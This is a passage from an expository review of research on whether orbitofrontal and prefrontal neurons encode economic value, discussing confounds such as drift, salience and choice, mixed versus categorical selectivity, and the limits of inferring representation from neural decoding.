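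The other tests also have weaknesses. Harris's simulations produced many false positives with Fourier phase randomisation. The method forces the end of a scrambled series to join up smoothly with its beginning, which real drifting activity doesn't do, so the scrambled version predicts behaviour less well than the original. Shin and colleagues had checked that their tests gave about 5% false positives, but the activity of their simulated neurons returned quickly to average. Each trial kept 80% of the previous trial's deviation, so only 11% remained after ten trials. In Harris's simulations, the shifts in activity lasted. How far to trust the Fourier results depends on which simulation better resembles real neurons.

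A pseudosession test is exact when the experimenter randomly generates the variable, such as the timing of blocks. Action values also depend on the rat's choices, which the experimenter can only model. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that their models may miss slow changes in motivation. Harris and Miller (2023) later described conditional randomisation, an exact test for experiments where the stimuli depend on the subject's earlier actions.

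The most persuasive evidence in the reply comes from session permutation, which found action-value signals even though the block structure made them harder to detect. This is good evidence that drift doesn't explain everything, but it doesn't settle whether the neurons encode policy rather than value. Many of the neurons that followed an action value also followed the sum or the difference of the two values. The researchers found a similar mixture in monkeys choosing between smaller, sooner and larger, later amounts of juice, where the values varied from trial to trial. The peer reviewers of Shin and colleagues were broadly sceptical that anyone could separate policy from value this way, or that the distinction was worth making. One pointed out that a neuron can respond to an option's value relative to the alternative and still encode value.

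Drift is much less of a threat to the original findings in OFC than to studies in which people or animals learn values from past rewards. In Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's juice task, the offers changed unpredictably from trial to trial, so value had no slow trend that could correlate with a slow change in a neuron's firing.

### Attention, vigour and the choice itself

Randomizing offers doesn't remove variables that change with value on every trial. One such variable is salience, meaning how much something matters to the animal. A valuable option attracts attention, and a neuron that follows salience would fire more for a large reward than for a small one, as a value-coding neuron can. Experiments can separate salience from value by including penalties, which are important but bad. A neuron that follows value should fire most for a large reward and least for a large penalty, or the reverse,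 while one that follows salience should respond strongly to both.

In 2012, Marvin Leathers and Carl Olson tested whether neurons in the lateral intraparietal area follow action value or salience. The neurons fired strongly before an eye movement that would earn a large reward, as Platt and Glimcher had found, but also before one that would bring a large penalty. Leathers and Olson concluded that the neurons followed salience, not action value. Glimcher, Platt and several other researchers disputed this in a published comment. Even so, earlier experiments that varied only the size or probability of a reward could not have distinguished salience from action value.

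Animals also tend to move faster and try harder for larger rewards. Activity that prepares a vigorous movement will therefore correlate with value, and so will signals from the muscles and the senses once the movement begins. Experimenters can measure the movement and include it in their regressions, but measuring speed won't fully capture effort. In 2004 Matthew Roesch and Carl Olson instead separated value from motivation by promising monkeys a reward for success and threatening a penalty for failure. A larger penalty makes the monkey try harder but worsens its situation. The activity of neurons in OFC varied with the value of the situation, while the activity of neurons in premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, varied with the monkey's motivation.

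Choice is harder to separate from value, because animals usually choose the more valuable option. Some experimenters instruct the animal which action to take and vary the reward independently, so that the action no longer predicts the value. Another approach is to keep one option the same and change the alternative. LoFaro and colleagues fixed the alternative at $5, and their typical participant would usually choose an even chance of $20, which had a value of 3.02, over the $5. If the alternative were a certain $8, worth 8^0.6, or 3.48, the same person would usually refuse the gamble. A signal for the gamble's value should be the same in both cases, while a signal for accepting it should change.

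Value is also used for learning, and Miller and colleagues have used a rat task that separates the values used for learning from the correlated values used for choosing. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv add that surprise, arousal and the identity of the stimulus or reward can be mistaken for value. They warn that covert attention, which shifts without eye movements, may be impossible to control for, and that a task with enough controls may be so unnatural that its results don't apply to ordinary choices.

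### How aligning the data can create a choice signal

How researchers line up their trials can also produce a misleading signal. If the brain chooses by accumulating evidence, as in the models that Cavanagh and colleagues favour, a signal of that accumulation should rise to a peak at the response, and rise more steeply when the choice is easy. Researchers had reported such a signal in electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp.

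In *Common neural choice signals can emerge artefactually amid multiple distinct value signals*, Frömer, Nassar and colleagues (2024) recorded EEG while people chose between pairs of consumer goods. Participants rated each item beforehand, and afterwards rated how much they liked each pair and how confident they were in each choice. These ratings can be used to separate the overall attractiveness of a pair from the ease of the choice, either of which could pass for "value". A pair of items rated 8 and 8 is more attractive overall than a pair rated 9 and 3, but the choice is much harder.

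Separate signals tracked the overall appeal of a pair and the ease of the choice. The appeal signal was tied to the moment the items appeared and peaked about 0.7 seconds later. The ease signal was tied to the response and peaked more than half a second before it. Neither behaved like accumulating evidence. The ease signal came too early, and it was larger before easy choices, whereas the theory predicts that activity leading up to the response is larger for hard ones.

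Frömer and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had mistaken a reaction to the options for a build-up towards the choice. Suppose every pair of items produces an identical burst of activity that peaks 600 milliseconds after the items appear. The peak then comes 100 milliseconds before a response made at 700 milliseconds, but 500 milliseconds before one made at 1,100 milliseconds. When a researcher aligns the trials by response and averages them, the bursts from fast trials bunch together near the response and look like a steep climb, while those from slow trials spread out and look like a shallow one. People in the experiment chose faster when the items were more attractive or further apart in value, so the average could vary with value even if the burst itself never changed.

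To test this explanation, the researchers reanalysed four earlier datasets, one from choices between snacks and three from perceptual judgements. The usual analysis found the signature of accumulating evidence before the response in all four. When they then fitted activity related to the stimulus and activity related to the response in a single model, which separates signals that overlap in time, the signature disappeared from all four.

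The brain may still accumulate evidence. In simulations by Frömer and colleagues, the combined model sometimes assigned a real accumulation signal to the stimulus, because the time needed to produce a movement varied. One of the four datasets had a stimulus-related pattern that accumulation could explain, and another was ambiguous. EEG also sums the activity of many neurons, so these results don't show what single neurons do. But they weaken any argument that a value-related signal must be part of the choice because it rises just before the response.

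### Can an animal choose without computing values?

Hayden and Niv (2021) make a more fundamental objection. By "value" they mean a single quantity that places goods of every kind on one scale, so that an orange has a definite worth even when there is nothing to compare it with. They accept that the brain can compute such values when it has to, but doubt that it normally does so to make choices. They argue that neurons would correlate with value whether or not it does.

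Hayden and Niv's main alternative is that animals learn directly which actions to take. In the actor-critic model, the critic learns how much reward to expect from a situation as a whole. When an action turns out better than the critic expected, the actor becomes more likely to repeat it. Hayden and Niv give the example of four actions that earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Partway through learning, the actor's tendencies to take them might be 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2. Nobody could recover the values from these tendencies, since the last two actions earn the same amount but have very different tendencies. Yet the tendencies have a correlation of 0.67 with the drops of juice, so an experimenter who recorded neurons encoding them would probably report a value signal.

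They also cite behaviour that seems to fit this account. In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. They later tended to choose the better punishing option over the worse rewarding one, although the rewarding one was worth more. They could have learned to favour one option and avoid the other within each pair, but they could also have learned values on a scale that adjusted to each pair. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against values on a fixed scale than against values in general.

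The strongest defence of value in OFC comes from the details of the juice task. A learned tendency to look left or right can't explain the value signals, which didn't depend on the side or the eye movement. A learned preference for one juice can't easily explain offer value cells either. For the monkey in the first example of a fitted curve, whose ρ was about 2, raising the offer of juice B from one drop to four against one drop of juice A lowers the probability of choosing A from 92% to about 9%. An offer value cell for juice A should keep firing at the same rate, because the offer of A hasn't changed. In 2008 Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported that such cells also respond in much the same way to a juice when the experimenter replaces the alternative with a different juice.

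The evidence for a common scale comes from chosen value cells. The cell from Padoa-Schioppa's lecture responded to a drop of each juice roughly in proportion to what the drop was worth to the monkey. A neuron that tracks attention or effort might respond the same way, but Roesch and Olson's results make motivation a less likely explanation in OFC. Direct learning doesn't remove the need for a common scale. Hayden and Niv concede that standard models of learning from reward assume one whenever they add different kinds of reward together.

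Hayden and Niv reply that in most recordings, neurons' firing depends on the alternatives. In a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, OFC neurons responded weakly to a reward when the other reward in use was better, and strongly to the same reward when the other was worse. Defenders of value coding attribute this to range adaptation. Hayden and Niv think a simpler explanation is that the neurons represent a preference, which the brain can have only after comparing the options.

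They also object that OFC activity changes when experimenters shift people's preferences without changing the rewards, for example by directing attention to an item. This objection depends on their definition of value. If subjective value is whatever choices reveal, then value changes whenever preference does, and a value signal should change too. The drawback of that definition is that no experiment could then show that value and preference differ.

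Hayden and Niv propose a test that avoids some of these difficulties. If neurons represent value on a common scale, their response to a new combination of two pictures, each promising 0.1 millilitres of juice, should match their response to a different, single picture promising 0.2 millilitres. At the time, they knew of nobody who had tried it. A chosen value cell that responds to one drop of juice A as it does to ρ drops of juice B already puts the two juices on one scale. But each offer in the juice task contains only one kind of juice, so the recordings can't show whether the cell would add their values together.

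## What changes when neurons mix value with other variables?

A single neuron may respond to both value and choice, even when a task makes them vary independently. In *Mixed selectivity*, Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) say a neuron has mixed selectivity if its activity depends consistently on several statistically independent variables. The activity of a neuron with pure selectivity depends on only one.

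The mixing is linear if the neuron's firing rate is a weighted sum of the variables. Suppose a neuron fires 2 extra spikes per second for each drop of juice on offer, and 3 more whenever the monkey accepts the offer. Accepting adds 3 spikes per second whether the offer is one drop or eight. If the neuron instead responded to the number of drops only when the monkey accepted, no weighted sum would describe its firing, and the mixing would be nonlinear. Experimenters test for this by adding the product of the variables to a regression and checking whether the regression then predicts the firing rate better.

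Multiplexing is a related idea in which the same neurons carry several variables in different patterns of activity, at different times or at different frequencies. For example, a population might carry the size of an offer for half a second and then the choice.

Whether a neuron counts as mixed depends on which variables the experimenter chooses. Tye and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise, which is mixed for the two kinds of praise but pure for praise in general. Value raises the same difficulty. Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, write the value of a drink roughly as

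V = d × q × p^α × e^(−t/τ)

where d is how much the animal likes the drink, q is the quantity, p is the probability of getting it and t is the delay. The exponent α reflects the animal's attitude to risk, and τ its patience. A neuron that follows V is a nonlinear mixture of quantity, probability and delay, but it has pure selectivity for value.

### Two neurons that carry value and choice together

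Let v be the value of an offer, which is always at least 1, and let c be the choice, which is +1 for one option and −1 for the other. Two neurons fire at these rates:

r1 = v + c
r2 = v − c

Each neuron mixes value with choice, but later neurons could recover both variables exactly. The value is (r1 + r2)/2, and the choice is (r1 − r2)/2. The table shows what happens to the two readouts on a trial where the value is 3 and the choice is −1, so r1 = 2 and r2 = 4.

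| Intervention | Value readout | Choice readout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −1 |
| Silence neuron 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Silence neuron 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Raise neuron 1 by 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Raise both neurons by 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Raise neuron 1 by 2 and lower neuron 2 by 2 | 3 | +1 |

Silencing either neuron damages both readouts. With neuron 2 silent, each readout equals (v + c)/2, which mixes value and choice. An experimenter who silenced neuron 2 and saw the animal's behaviour change couldn't tell which signal was responsible. Relearning the weights wouldn't separate the two, because one firing rate can't determine two unknowns. In a larger population, the remaining neurons could still be enough to recover both variables.

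Of the interventions, only raising the activity of both neurons by the same amount changes the value readout without changing the choice readout. Exciting a single neuron, even one that correlates well with value, changes both readouts.

A readout that adds up weighted firing rates works as well with this code as with one in which one neuron carries v and the other carries c. Tye and colleagues point out that pure and linearly mixed codes are equivalent in this respect, although pure neurons use less energy when firing rates can't be negative. A decoder's success therefore doesn't show which code the brain has.

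### What nonlinear mixing makes decodable

Nonlinear mixing does more than rearrange information. Tye and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that smells banana or strawberry on another mouse's breath and then finds one of the two fruits. The mouse should eat the fruit if it matches the smell on the breath, since the other mouse evidently survived eating it.

Suppose one neuron signals the breath (C = 0 for banana and 1 for strawberry) and another signals the fruit (S, with the same values). A downstream neuron gives C a weight of a and S a weight of b, and fires if the weighted sum passes a threshold. It can respond to strawberries and ignore the breath, but no choice of weights makes it respond only when the breath and fruit match. The two matching cases give sums of 0 and a + b, and the two mismatching cases give a and b. Each pair adds up to a + b, so the matches can't both be above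 the threshold while the mismatches are both below it.

Adding a third neuron that mixes the variables nonlinearly solves the problem. Suppose its firing rate is r = 1 − S × C, which is zero only when both the breath and the fruit are strawberry. The weighted sum 3 − C − S − 2r is then 1 for both matches and 0 for both mismatches.

There are 16 ways to divide four cases into two groups. A linear readout can make 14 of these divisions using the two pure neurons, and all 16 if it also uses the third neuron. The advantage grows quickly with the number of cases, provided that different neurons mix the variables differently. In *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) argue that mixing variables like this can also help a brain transmit information reliably through unreliable neurons.

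In a study of such mixing in prefrontal cortex, monkeys had to remember which two objects they had seen, and in what order, for one of two kinds of memory test. There were 24 combinations of objects, order and test. The experimenters added noise to the data from 237 neurons until no neuron had an average preference for one kind of test over the other. They could still decode the kind of test from the population, because the neurons responded differently to particular combinations. They also estimated that a linear readout of a large enough population could divide the 24 combinations into two groups in any of the 2^24 (nearly 17 million) possible ways.

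The monkeys can't have needed more than a tiny fraction of those groupings. This kind of code makes many variables decodable, including some that the brain never uses, and value could be one of those. The code may exist because it lets an animal learn new tasks by changing only the readout. The number of possible groupings fell when the monkeys made errors, which suggests that the richness of the code matters for behaviour, but not that any particular grouping does.

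Cross-validation can't expose such a by-product, because even an arbitrary grouping of offers is present in the activity on every trial. One useful check is whether value can be decoded better than arbitrary groupings of the same offers. Another is to test the decoder on offers left out of the fit. If the population represents value in an orderly way, a decoder fitted to offers of one, two and eight drops should place an offer of four drops between two and eight. A decoder fitted to an arbitrary grouping would have no basis for predicting where the left-out offer belongs.

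### Separate value and choice signals in a mixed population

Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020), in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, looked for a mixed code of this kind in OFC. On each trial, a monkey saw a randomly chosen offer of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 yellow icons, each worth a drop of juice. It could accept by keeping its gaze fixed for 4 seconds (monkey N) or 6.5 seconds (monkey K), or reject by looking away. The monkeys accepted larger offers more often. The researchers recorded from 68 units in monkey N and 342 in monkey K, where a unit was either a single neuron or a few neurons whose signals couldn't be separated.

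They regressed each unit's firing rate on three variables: the size of the offer, the choice, and the expected reward, which is the size of the offer if the monkey accepts and zero if it rejects. This gives a list of weights for each variable, one per unit. Multiplying each unit's activity by its weight and adding up the results gives the population's signal for that variable, a single number. Each list of weights defines a dimension of the population's activity.

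The weights for each variable followed a bell curve. If each unit had specialised in one variable, most of these weights would have been close to zero and a few would have been large. Units also encoded two or more variables about as often as expected if each variable's weights were assigned at random. A separate analysis of single neurons confirmed that the mixing didn't come from grouping specialised neurons together.

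The three lists of weights were at most modestly correlated, so the population carried three separable signals:

- The offer signal appeared soon after the icons, was the same whether the monkey accepted or rejected, and had gone by 1.5 seconds.
- The expected reward signal began as early as half a second after the icons and distinguished the sizes of accepted offers only.
- The choice signal separated accepted from rejected offers from about 2 seconds.

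The monkeys had usually decided by the time the choice signal appeared. Half of all rejections came within 0.92 seconds in monkey N and 1.3 seconds in monkey K. Kimmel and colleagues conclude that the signal probably reflected the decision rather than predicted it, and found no sign that single responses to an offer predicted the choice.

The population also changed how it encoded offer size over time. One set of weights lasted about half a second, then a weaker and very different set replaced it for about three seconds. A downstream neuron with fixed connections tuned to the first set would barely respond to the second, so the same information could serve one purpose early in the trial and another later. Just before the next trial, information about the previous one moved to another set of weights, which would keep old offers from being confused with new ones.

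Kimmel and colleagues showed that simple fixed connections would be enough to separate the signals, but not that any neuron downstream of OFC has those connections. The researchers found the weights that separate the signals by regression on variables they had chosen in advance.

### Neurons that specialise in one variable

The juice experiments described earlier instead found groups of neurons for offer value, chosen value and chosen juice. Onken and colleagues, who include Padoa-Schioppa, argue that part of the disagreement comes from confusing whether a single neuron's selectivity is pure or mixed with whether a population's representation is categorical, meaning that its neurons fall into distinct groups. If half of the neurons in OFC fired like r1 and the other half like r2, every neuron would be mixed but the population would still be categorical.

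Researchers tested for groups among 1,008 neurons in monkeys choosing between two juices, without first deciding what the neurons encode. They represented each neuron's activity in one time window as a point in a space of nine or ten dimensions, one for each combination of offers and choice. They used an algorithm to look for clusters of points, and only afterwards checked which variables best matched the clusters. They found clear clusters, which disappeared when they shuffled the responses. When they allowed four variables, the best match was the value of juice A, the value of juice B, the chosen value and the chosen juice, as in the earlier work.

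The number of groups is less certain. By the researchers' own measure, the best fit had two variables, the value of juice A when chosen and the value of juice B when chosen. They attribute this to correlations between the variables and to the measure's penalty for extra groups. They also showed that their laboratory's previous test for categories could find groups where there were none and miss real ones.

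In 2018 Tommy Blanchard and colleagues found no distinct categories of neurons in monkey OFC. Their monkeys chose between two gambles that differed in the amount at stake and in whether the monkey would learn the result early. The neurons' weights for these two variables showed no clusters. Onken and colleagues reply that the neurons might have specialised in something else, such as the value of the gamble of a particular colour. The same reply applies in part to Kimmel and colleagues, whose task offered only one kind of juice and so couldn't show whether neurons specialise by juice.

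Other laboratories have also found evidence for groups. O'Neill and Schultz (2018), in *Predictive coding of the statistical parameters of uncertain rewards by orbitofrontal neurons*, found that mostly separate sets of OFC neurons coded a reward's expected value, its risk and its probability. Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, trained rats on a task that combined perceptual judgements with choices based on value. Their clustering algorithm found nine groups of OFC neurons, and each group's activity matched one variable in a model of the rats' choices, such as confidence or value.

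Hirokawa and colleagues also used engineered viruses to identify the OFC neurons that project to the striatum. They found that these neurons carried a sustained signal of a single variable, the overall value of the expected reward. According to Medical Xpress' *Key mystery about how the brain produces cognition is finally understood* (2019), the neurons fired more when the expected reward was low.

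But neurons can fall into groups and still mix value with other variables. *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards* reports five clusters in the lateral OFC of rats, one of which resembled the neurons that project to the striatum. Neurons in all five clusters encoded the rat's left or right choice, its history of rewards and whether it had just received one.

Mice have similar groups of neurons to monkeys. However, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that the neurons in mice were organised by the side an offer was on, whereas those in monkeys were organised by the type of juice.

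*The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2026), by Padoa-Schioppa and his colleagues, covers 9,347 neurons from 14 mice, and 2,708 of those neurons responded to the task. In earlier work, the researchers had assigned each neuron to the one variable that fitted it best. This time they used LASSO, a form of regression that sets weak weights to exactly zero, and counted the variables that remained for each neuron. They found one variable in 48% of the neurons, two in 17%, three in 14% and four or more in the rest.

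The researchers warn against reading too much into these figures. Several of the seven variables were correlated, so a neuron that followed one of them could seem to follow two. The count also covered the whole trial, so a neuron with a value signal early and a choice signal later would count as mixed even if it never carried both at once. The figures could also understate mixing, because LASSO drops weak effects that may be real.

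The main result held whether or not the analysis allowed neurons to mix value with other variables. Neurons in the upper layers of OFC mostly encoded the values of the two juices, and those in a deeper layer mostly encoded the side the mouse chose. A decoder given only a neuron's weights identified the neuron's layer correctly 78% of the time. The dispute over single neurons therefore matters less for some conclusions about the circuit than it might seem.

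In a 2025 conference poster, Padoa-Schioppa, Crimmins and others reported that most OFC neurons were mixed, but that the population was categorical for some variables and not for others. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues analysed more than 14,000 units from 43 cortical regions in the International Brain Laboratory's mouse recordings. Across the whole cortex, neurons fell into categories that followed the regions, but categories were rare within a region.

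Several laboratories have found groups of neurons in OFC using methods that don't assume the groups exist, so the evidence for them is good. The evidence that each neuron in a group carries only one variable is much weaker.

### From value to choice within a neuron

What a neuron encodes may also change during a decision. In *A dynamic code for economic object valuation in prefrontal cortex neurons*, Tsutsui, Grabenhorst and colleagues (2016) recorded 205 neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys chose between two pictures whose chances of bringing a reward changed without warning. Once a reward was assigned to a picture, it stayed there until the monkey chose that picture. If a picture had a 20% chance of being assigned a reward on each trial, the chance that it held one would rise to 36% after the monkey passed it over once and to 49% after twice.

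Tsutsui and colleagues estimated each picture's value from the monkey's past rewards and choices. Value explained some of the firing of 119 neurons (58%). Before the pictures appeared on a trial, 98 of 611 responses (16%) met the strictest criterion: they tracked the value of one picture but not the value of the other or the choice. Value signals tended to come before choice signals, and some neurons switched from signaling value to signaling choice. The researchers take this as evidence that single neurons help convert values into choices.

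The values in this task were learned from experience, so slow drift in a neuron's firing could be mistaken for a value signal. Tsutsui and colleagues compared their results with shuffled data, but shuffling normally destroys drift, so the comparison can't rule it out. Drift is a less likely explanation because each picture's chance of reward rose and fell quickly, and a drifting neuron wouldn't follow those changes. Even without drift, a neuron that carries value and then choice might be converting one into the other, or it might receive both from elsewhere.

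A population of neurons can also encode value well when most of its individual neurons do not. Ferrari-Toniolo and Schultz, in *Reliable population code for subjective economic value from heterogeneous neuronal signals*, tested monkeys with rewards of many sizes and probabilities. They first checked that the monkeys' choices obeyed the continuity axiom, which requires that, for any three rewards, the chooser values some gamble between the best and the worst exactly as much as the middle one. The population signal in OFC matched the monkeys' choices well, although most individual neurons did not.

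Suppose a monkey is indifferent between a gamble and a certain reward. One neuron fires 12 spikes per second for the gamble and 8 for the certain reward, and another does the opposite. Neither neuron's firing matches the monkey's indifference, but their average does, at 10 spikes per second for both options. Such a match shows that the population contains an accurate value signal, but not that the brain takes the average.

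Different kinds of recording can also pick up different signals from the same tissue. Local field potentials are voltage changes that, unlike spikes, reflect the combined activity of many cells. Tye and colleagues suggest that rhythms in these potentials could select which mixed neurons take part in a computation at a given moment. *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* used high-gamma activity, the fast part of the field potential, in people with electrodes implanted for epilepsy. As they reported how much they valued snacks, activity at some OFC sites rose with the value of the current snack, while the value of earlier snacks altered the signal at others. Researchers might therefore decode value from field potentials without learning which neurons' spikes carry it to the rest of the brain.

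### Changing value and nothing else

If neurons specialise, an experimenter who wants to change value must target the right group. It may be possible to select neurons by their connections, as with the OFC neurons that project to the striatum in rats. Those neurons fire more when the expected reward is low, so exciting them should make an option seem worse, if later neurons use their activity as a value signal. It may also be possible to select neurons by location in mouse OFC, where neurons with similar responses tend to lie near one another, but Kimmel and colleagues found no such arrangement in their monkeys. Where the groups are intermixed, experimenters have had to find tasks in which exciting all of them at once should still change choices in a particular way.

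Shifting the value signal in a mixed population calls for raising or lowering each neuron's firing according to its weight for value. Exciting every neuron equally may barely shift the signal. Tsutsui and colleagues found 131 value effects in which firing rose with value and 142 in which it fell. If each effect came from a different neuron and all were equally strong, exciting all 273 neurons by the same amount would shift the population's value signal only 4% as much as the ideal pattern would, and in the wrong direction.

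Even the ideal pattern changes other variables if their weights overlap with those for value. If the weights for value and choice, centred on zero and scaled to the same length, have a correlation of 0.3, raising the population's value signal by 1 will raise its choice signal by 0.3. The right pattern can also change over time. In the monkeys that Kimmel and colleagues studied, the right pattern for the first half second after an offer would have had little effect on the offer signal a second later. Silencing is even less selective, because removing a random half of a mixed population weakens every variable it carries.

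These calculations use the weights with which neurons encode value, which an experimenter can measure. But the effect on behaviour depends on the weights that later neurons apply to this activity, which may be different. In the two-neuron example, raising r1 and lowering r2 by the same amount changes only the choice readout. If the brain estimated value as 0.8 × r1 + 0.2 × r2, however, the same intervention would change its estimate of value too.

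## Does successful decoding show that the brain uses the information?

Experimenters seldom know what weights later neurons apply to a population's activity, so they often use a linear decoder as a substitute for those neurons. If the decoder recovers value from OFC, they conclude that OFC represents value. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue that this inference relies on a false principle, which they call the decoder's dictum. According to the dictum, being able to decode information from a pattern of activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information.

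### The case for the dictum and against it

Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind the dictum. If a decoder can tell two conditions apart, the activity must contain information about the difference. If the brain stores information in the joint activity of many neurons, that information must be extractable, or the activity would not be a code. On this view, a representation is a state that carries information in a form the brain can use. A linear decoder takes a weighted sum of its inputs, which is roughly what a single neuron does, so a neuron should be able to extract in one step whatever a linear decoder can.

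Ritchie and colleagues reject the last step. A neuron could compute a weighted sum, but that doesn't show that any neuron computes this one. The fitting procedure searches for any combination of inputs that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. Researchers already distrust nonlinear decoders for this reason, since a powerful enough one could extract almost anything. Ritchie and colleagues think linear decoders are "informationally greedy" too.

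Their main example is primary visual cortex, where neurons that prefer similar line orientations cluster in columns one or two millimetres across. Decoders can recover orientation from fMRI voxels larger than these columns, and researchers still disagree about how. The voxels may sample the columns unevenly, or the decoder may rely on large-scale biases in the cortex's map of the visual field, or on responses to the edges of the stimulus. So although the neurons certainly encode orientation, the decoder may be using something else. Higher decoding accuracy also doesn't reliably show which region specialises in a feature. Seymour and colleagues decoded motion with 86% accuracy from primary visual cortex, but with only 65% from V5/MT+, the region that specialises in motion.

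de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, make a related distinction between information available to the experimenter and information available to the rest of the brain. They use the example of a thermostat, in which a wire connects a temperature gauge to a heater. If the heater runs whenever current flows, anyone who measures the current knows whether the heater is on. If each pulse of current instead switches the heater from on to off or back again, the same measurement is useless without knowing what state the heater was in before. What the current conveys depends on the device that receives it.

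A neuron in V2 receives input from only a small part of primary visual cortex, while an fMRI decoder often uses signals from all of it. Similarly, concluding that the brain uses the information found by a value decoder fitted to hundreds of OFC neurons assumes that some later neuron or group of neurons has access to all of them. Information can also be present without serving its apparent function. de-Wit and colleagues cite a patient, AG, who is blind in much of the visual field but whose visual cortex still has a roughly normal map of it.

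### A decoder that works as a lookup table

Suppose a monkey learns that each of 16 pictures is worth one, two, three or four drops of juice, with four pictures at each value. An experimenter records 16 neurons, each of which fires at a rate of 1 for its own picture and 0 for the rest. Nothing in this activity reflects what a picture is worth. But if a decoder gives each neuron a weight equal to the value of its picture, the weighted sum always equals the value of the picture shown. The decoder is a lookup table, and the values are in its weights because the experimenter trained it on them.

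The neurons don't have to be this specialised. Let R be a table of average firing rates with one row for each picture and one column for each neuron, and let v be the list of the 16 values. The decoder needs a list of weights w such that

Rw = v

If no row of R is a weighted sum of the other rows, a solution exists for every v, including a list of random numbers. This requires at least 16 neurons, or 15 if the decoder can also add a constant, and a few hundred neurons with varied responses will usually be enough. A decoder fitted to the pixels of the image files would almost certainly work too, even though the files don't represent what the pictures are worth to a monkey.

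Noise would make the decoder less accurate, but ordinary cross-validation still wouldn't expose the problem, because it leaves out trials, not pictures.

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience*, provide measures that show what decoding misses here. Let s be the feature of interest and r the neural response. H is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable, and I(s; r) is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Then

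sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

If all 16 pictures appear equally often, the four levels of value have an entropy of 2 bits and the 16 responses have an entropy of 4 bits. The response determines the value, so the mutual information is 2 bits. Sensitivity is therefore 1, but specificity is 0.5 because half of the variation in the response is unrelated to value. Decoding accuracy mainly measures sensitivity. But low specificity doesn't rule out a value code, since a population that mixed value with choice would also have a specificity below 1.

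A better test is to leave out whole pictures. The experimenter fits the decoder to 15 pictures, uses it to predict the value of the sixteenth, and repeats this until every picture has been left out once. In the example, the neuron for the missing picture never fired during the fit, so the data don't constrain its weight. A decoder that keeps its weights as small as possible will set this one to zero and predict the average value of the other 15 pictures. That average is 2.4 drops when the missing picture is worth four drops and 2.6 when it is worth one, so the predictions are slightly lower for more valuable pictures.

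A region that fails this test may still play a part in valuation. A later neuron could learn the same 16 weights from experience. The region would then supply the picture's identity, the connections would supply its value, and silencing the region would disrupt choices.

### What a test on new pictures leaves open

A decoder can pass the stricter test by using a feature that correlates with value. Pohl and colleagues imagine an experimenter looking for neurons that represent whether an apple is ripe, using a variety that turns from green to red as it ripens. Neurons that encode only colour would pass, even with apples not used to train the decoder. They would fail if the experimenter added a variety that stays green when ripe. Similarly, if the more valuable pictures happened to be brighter, a decoder that relied on brightness would work on new pictures.

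A more informative test changes the value and keeps the picture the same, for example by letting the animal drink one juice until it has had enough. OFC passes a similar test with odours. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (Barack, 2025) describes how OFC neurons encode the rewards that odours predict, and how this coding weakens for an odour once the animal has drunk its fill of the matching juice, which wouldn't happen with a fixed code for the odour's identity.

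The decoder may also compute value itself. Suppose some neurons follow the logarithm of the number of drops on offer and others follow the logarithm of the probability of getting them. The expected amount is quantity times probability, and log(q × p) = log q + log p. A decoder that adds the two signals will therefore rank new offers correctly, giving four drops at 50% and eight drops at 25% the same score, even though no neuron in the region combines quantity with probability and perhaps none elsewhere does. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* demonstrates a similar problem in a simulation that decoded the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features, which works because the two systems map onto each other systematically.

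Finally, a region could pass all of these tests and still contain only an accurate copy of a value signal that no other part of the brain uses. Researchers who probe artificial networks face the same problem and have devised control tests that address part of it.

### Does a representation need a user?

Whether a copy of information that the brain doesn't use would count as a representation depends on the definition, and researchers don't share one. Favela and Machery (2023) surveyed 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers for *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* and found that they were unsure which kinds of brain activity involve representations. Respondents preferred causal descriptions, such as saying that a brain area "responds to" a face.

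The most permissive definition in common use treats anything that a weighted sum can recover as "explicitly represented". By that standard the 16-picture region explicitly represents value, which seems too permissive. A more plausible view also requires a fitting functional role. According to *Situated Neural Representations*, a neural representation has the power to track its target and to guide behaviour with respect to it. Offer value cells in OFC have a good claim to meet this standard, because they track value and could influence actions through OFC's projection to the striatum. But this claim rests on what the signal could do, and an experimenter could accept it without ever having changed a subject's choice.

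Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, argues that representation requires more than correlation. Correlations are common on his account, since one state carries information about another whenever it changes the other's probability. What a state represents depends on which of its correlations directly explain how the system succeeds at tasks that evolution, learning or its own survival has shaped it to perform. For example, cells in a frog's eye respond to little black things, which are often flies. Frogs have survived because these cells led them to food, so the correlation with food directly explains their success. The correlation with little black things explains it only when combined with the fact that such things tend to be edible.

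Philosophers often read accounts like this one as requiring a "consumer", a part of the system whose function is to use the representation. Shea says his account needs no dedicated consumer, although how the rest of the system uses a signal helps determine what it represents. An offer value cell would represent value if its correlation with value helped explain how monkeys manage to get the better juice. If monkeys chose in some other way, as Hayden and Niv suspect, the correlation would be incidental. A chosen value signal that came too late to affect the choice could still represent value if it helped the animal learn from the outcome.

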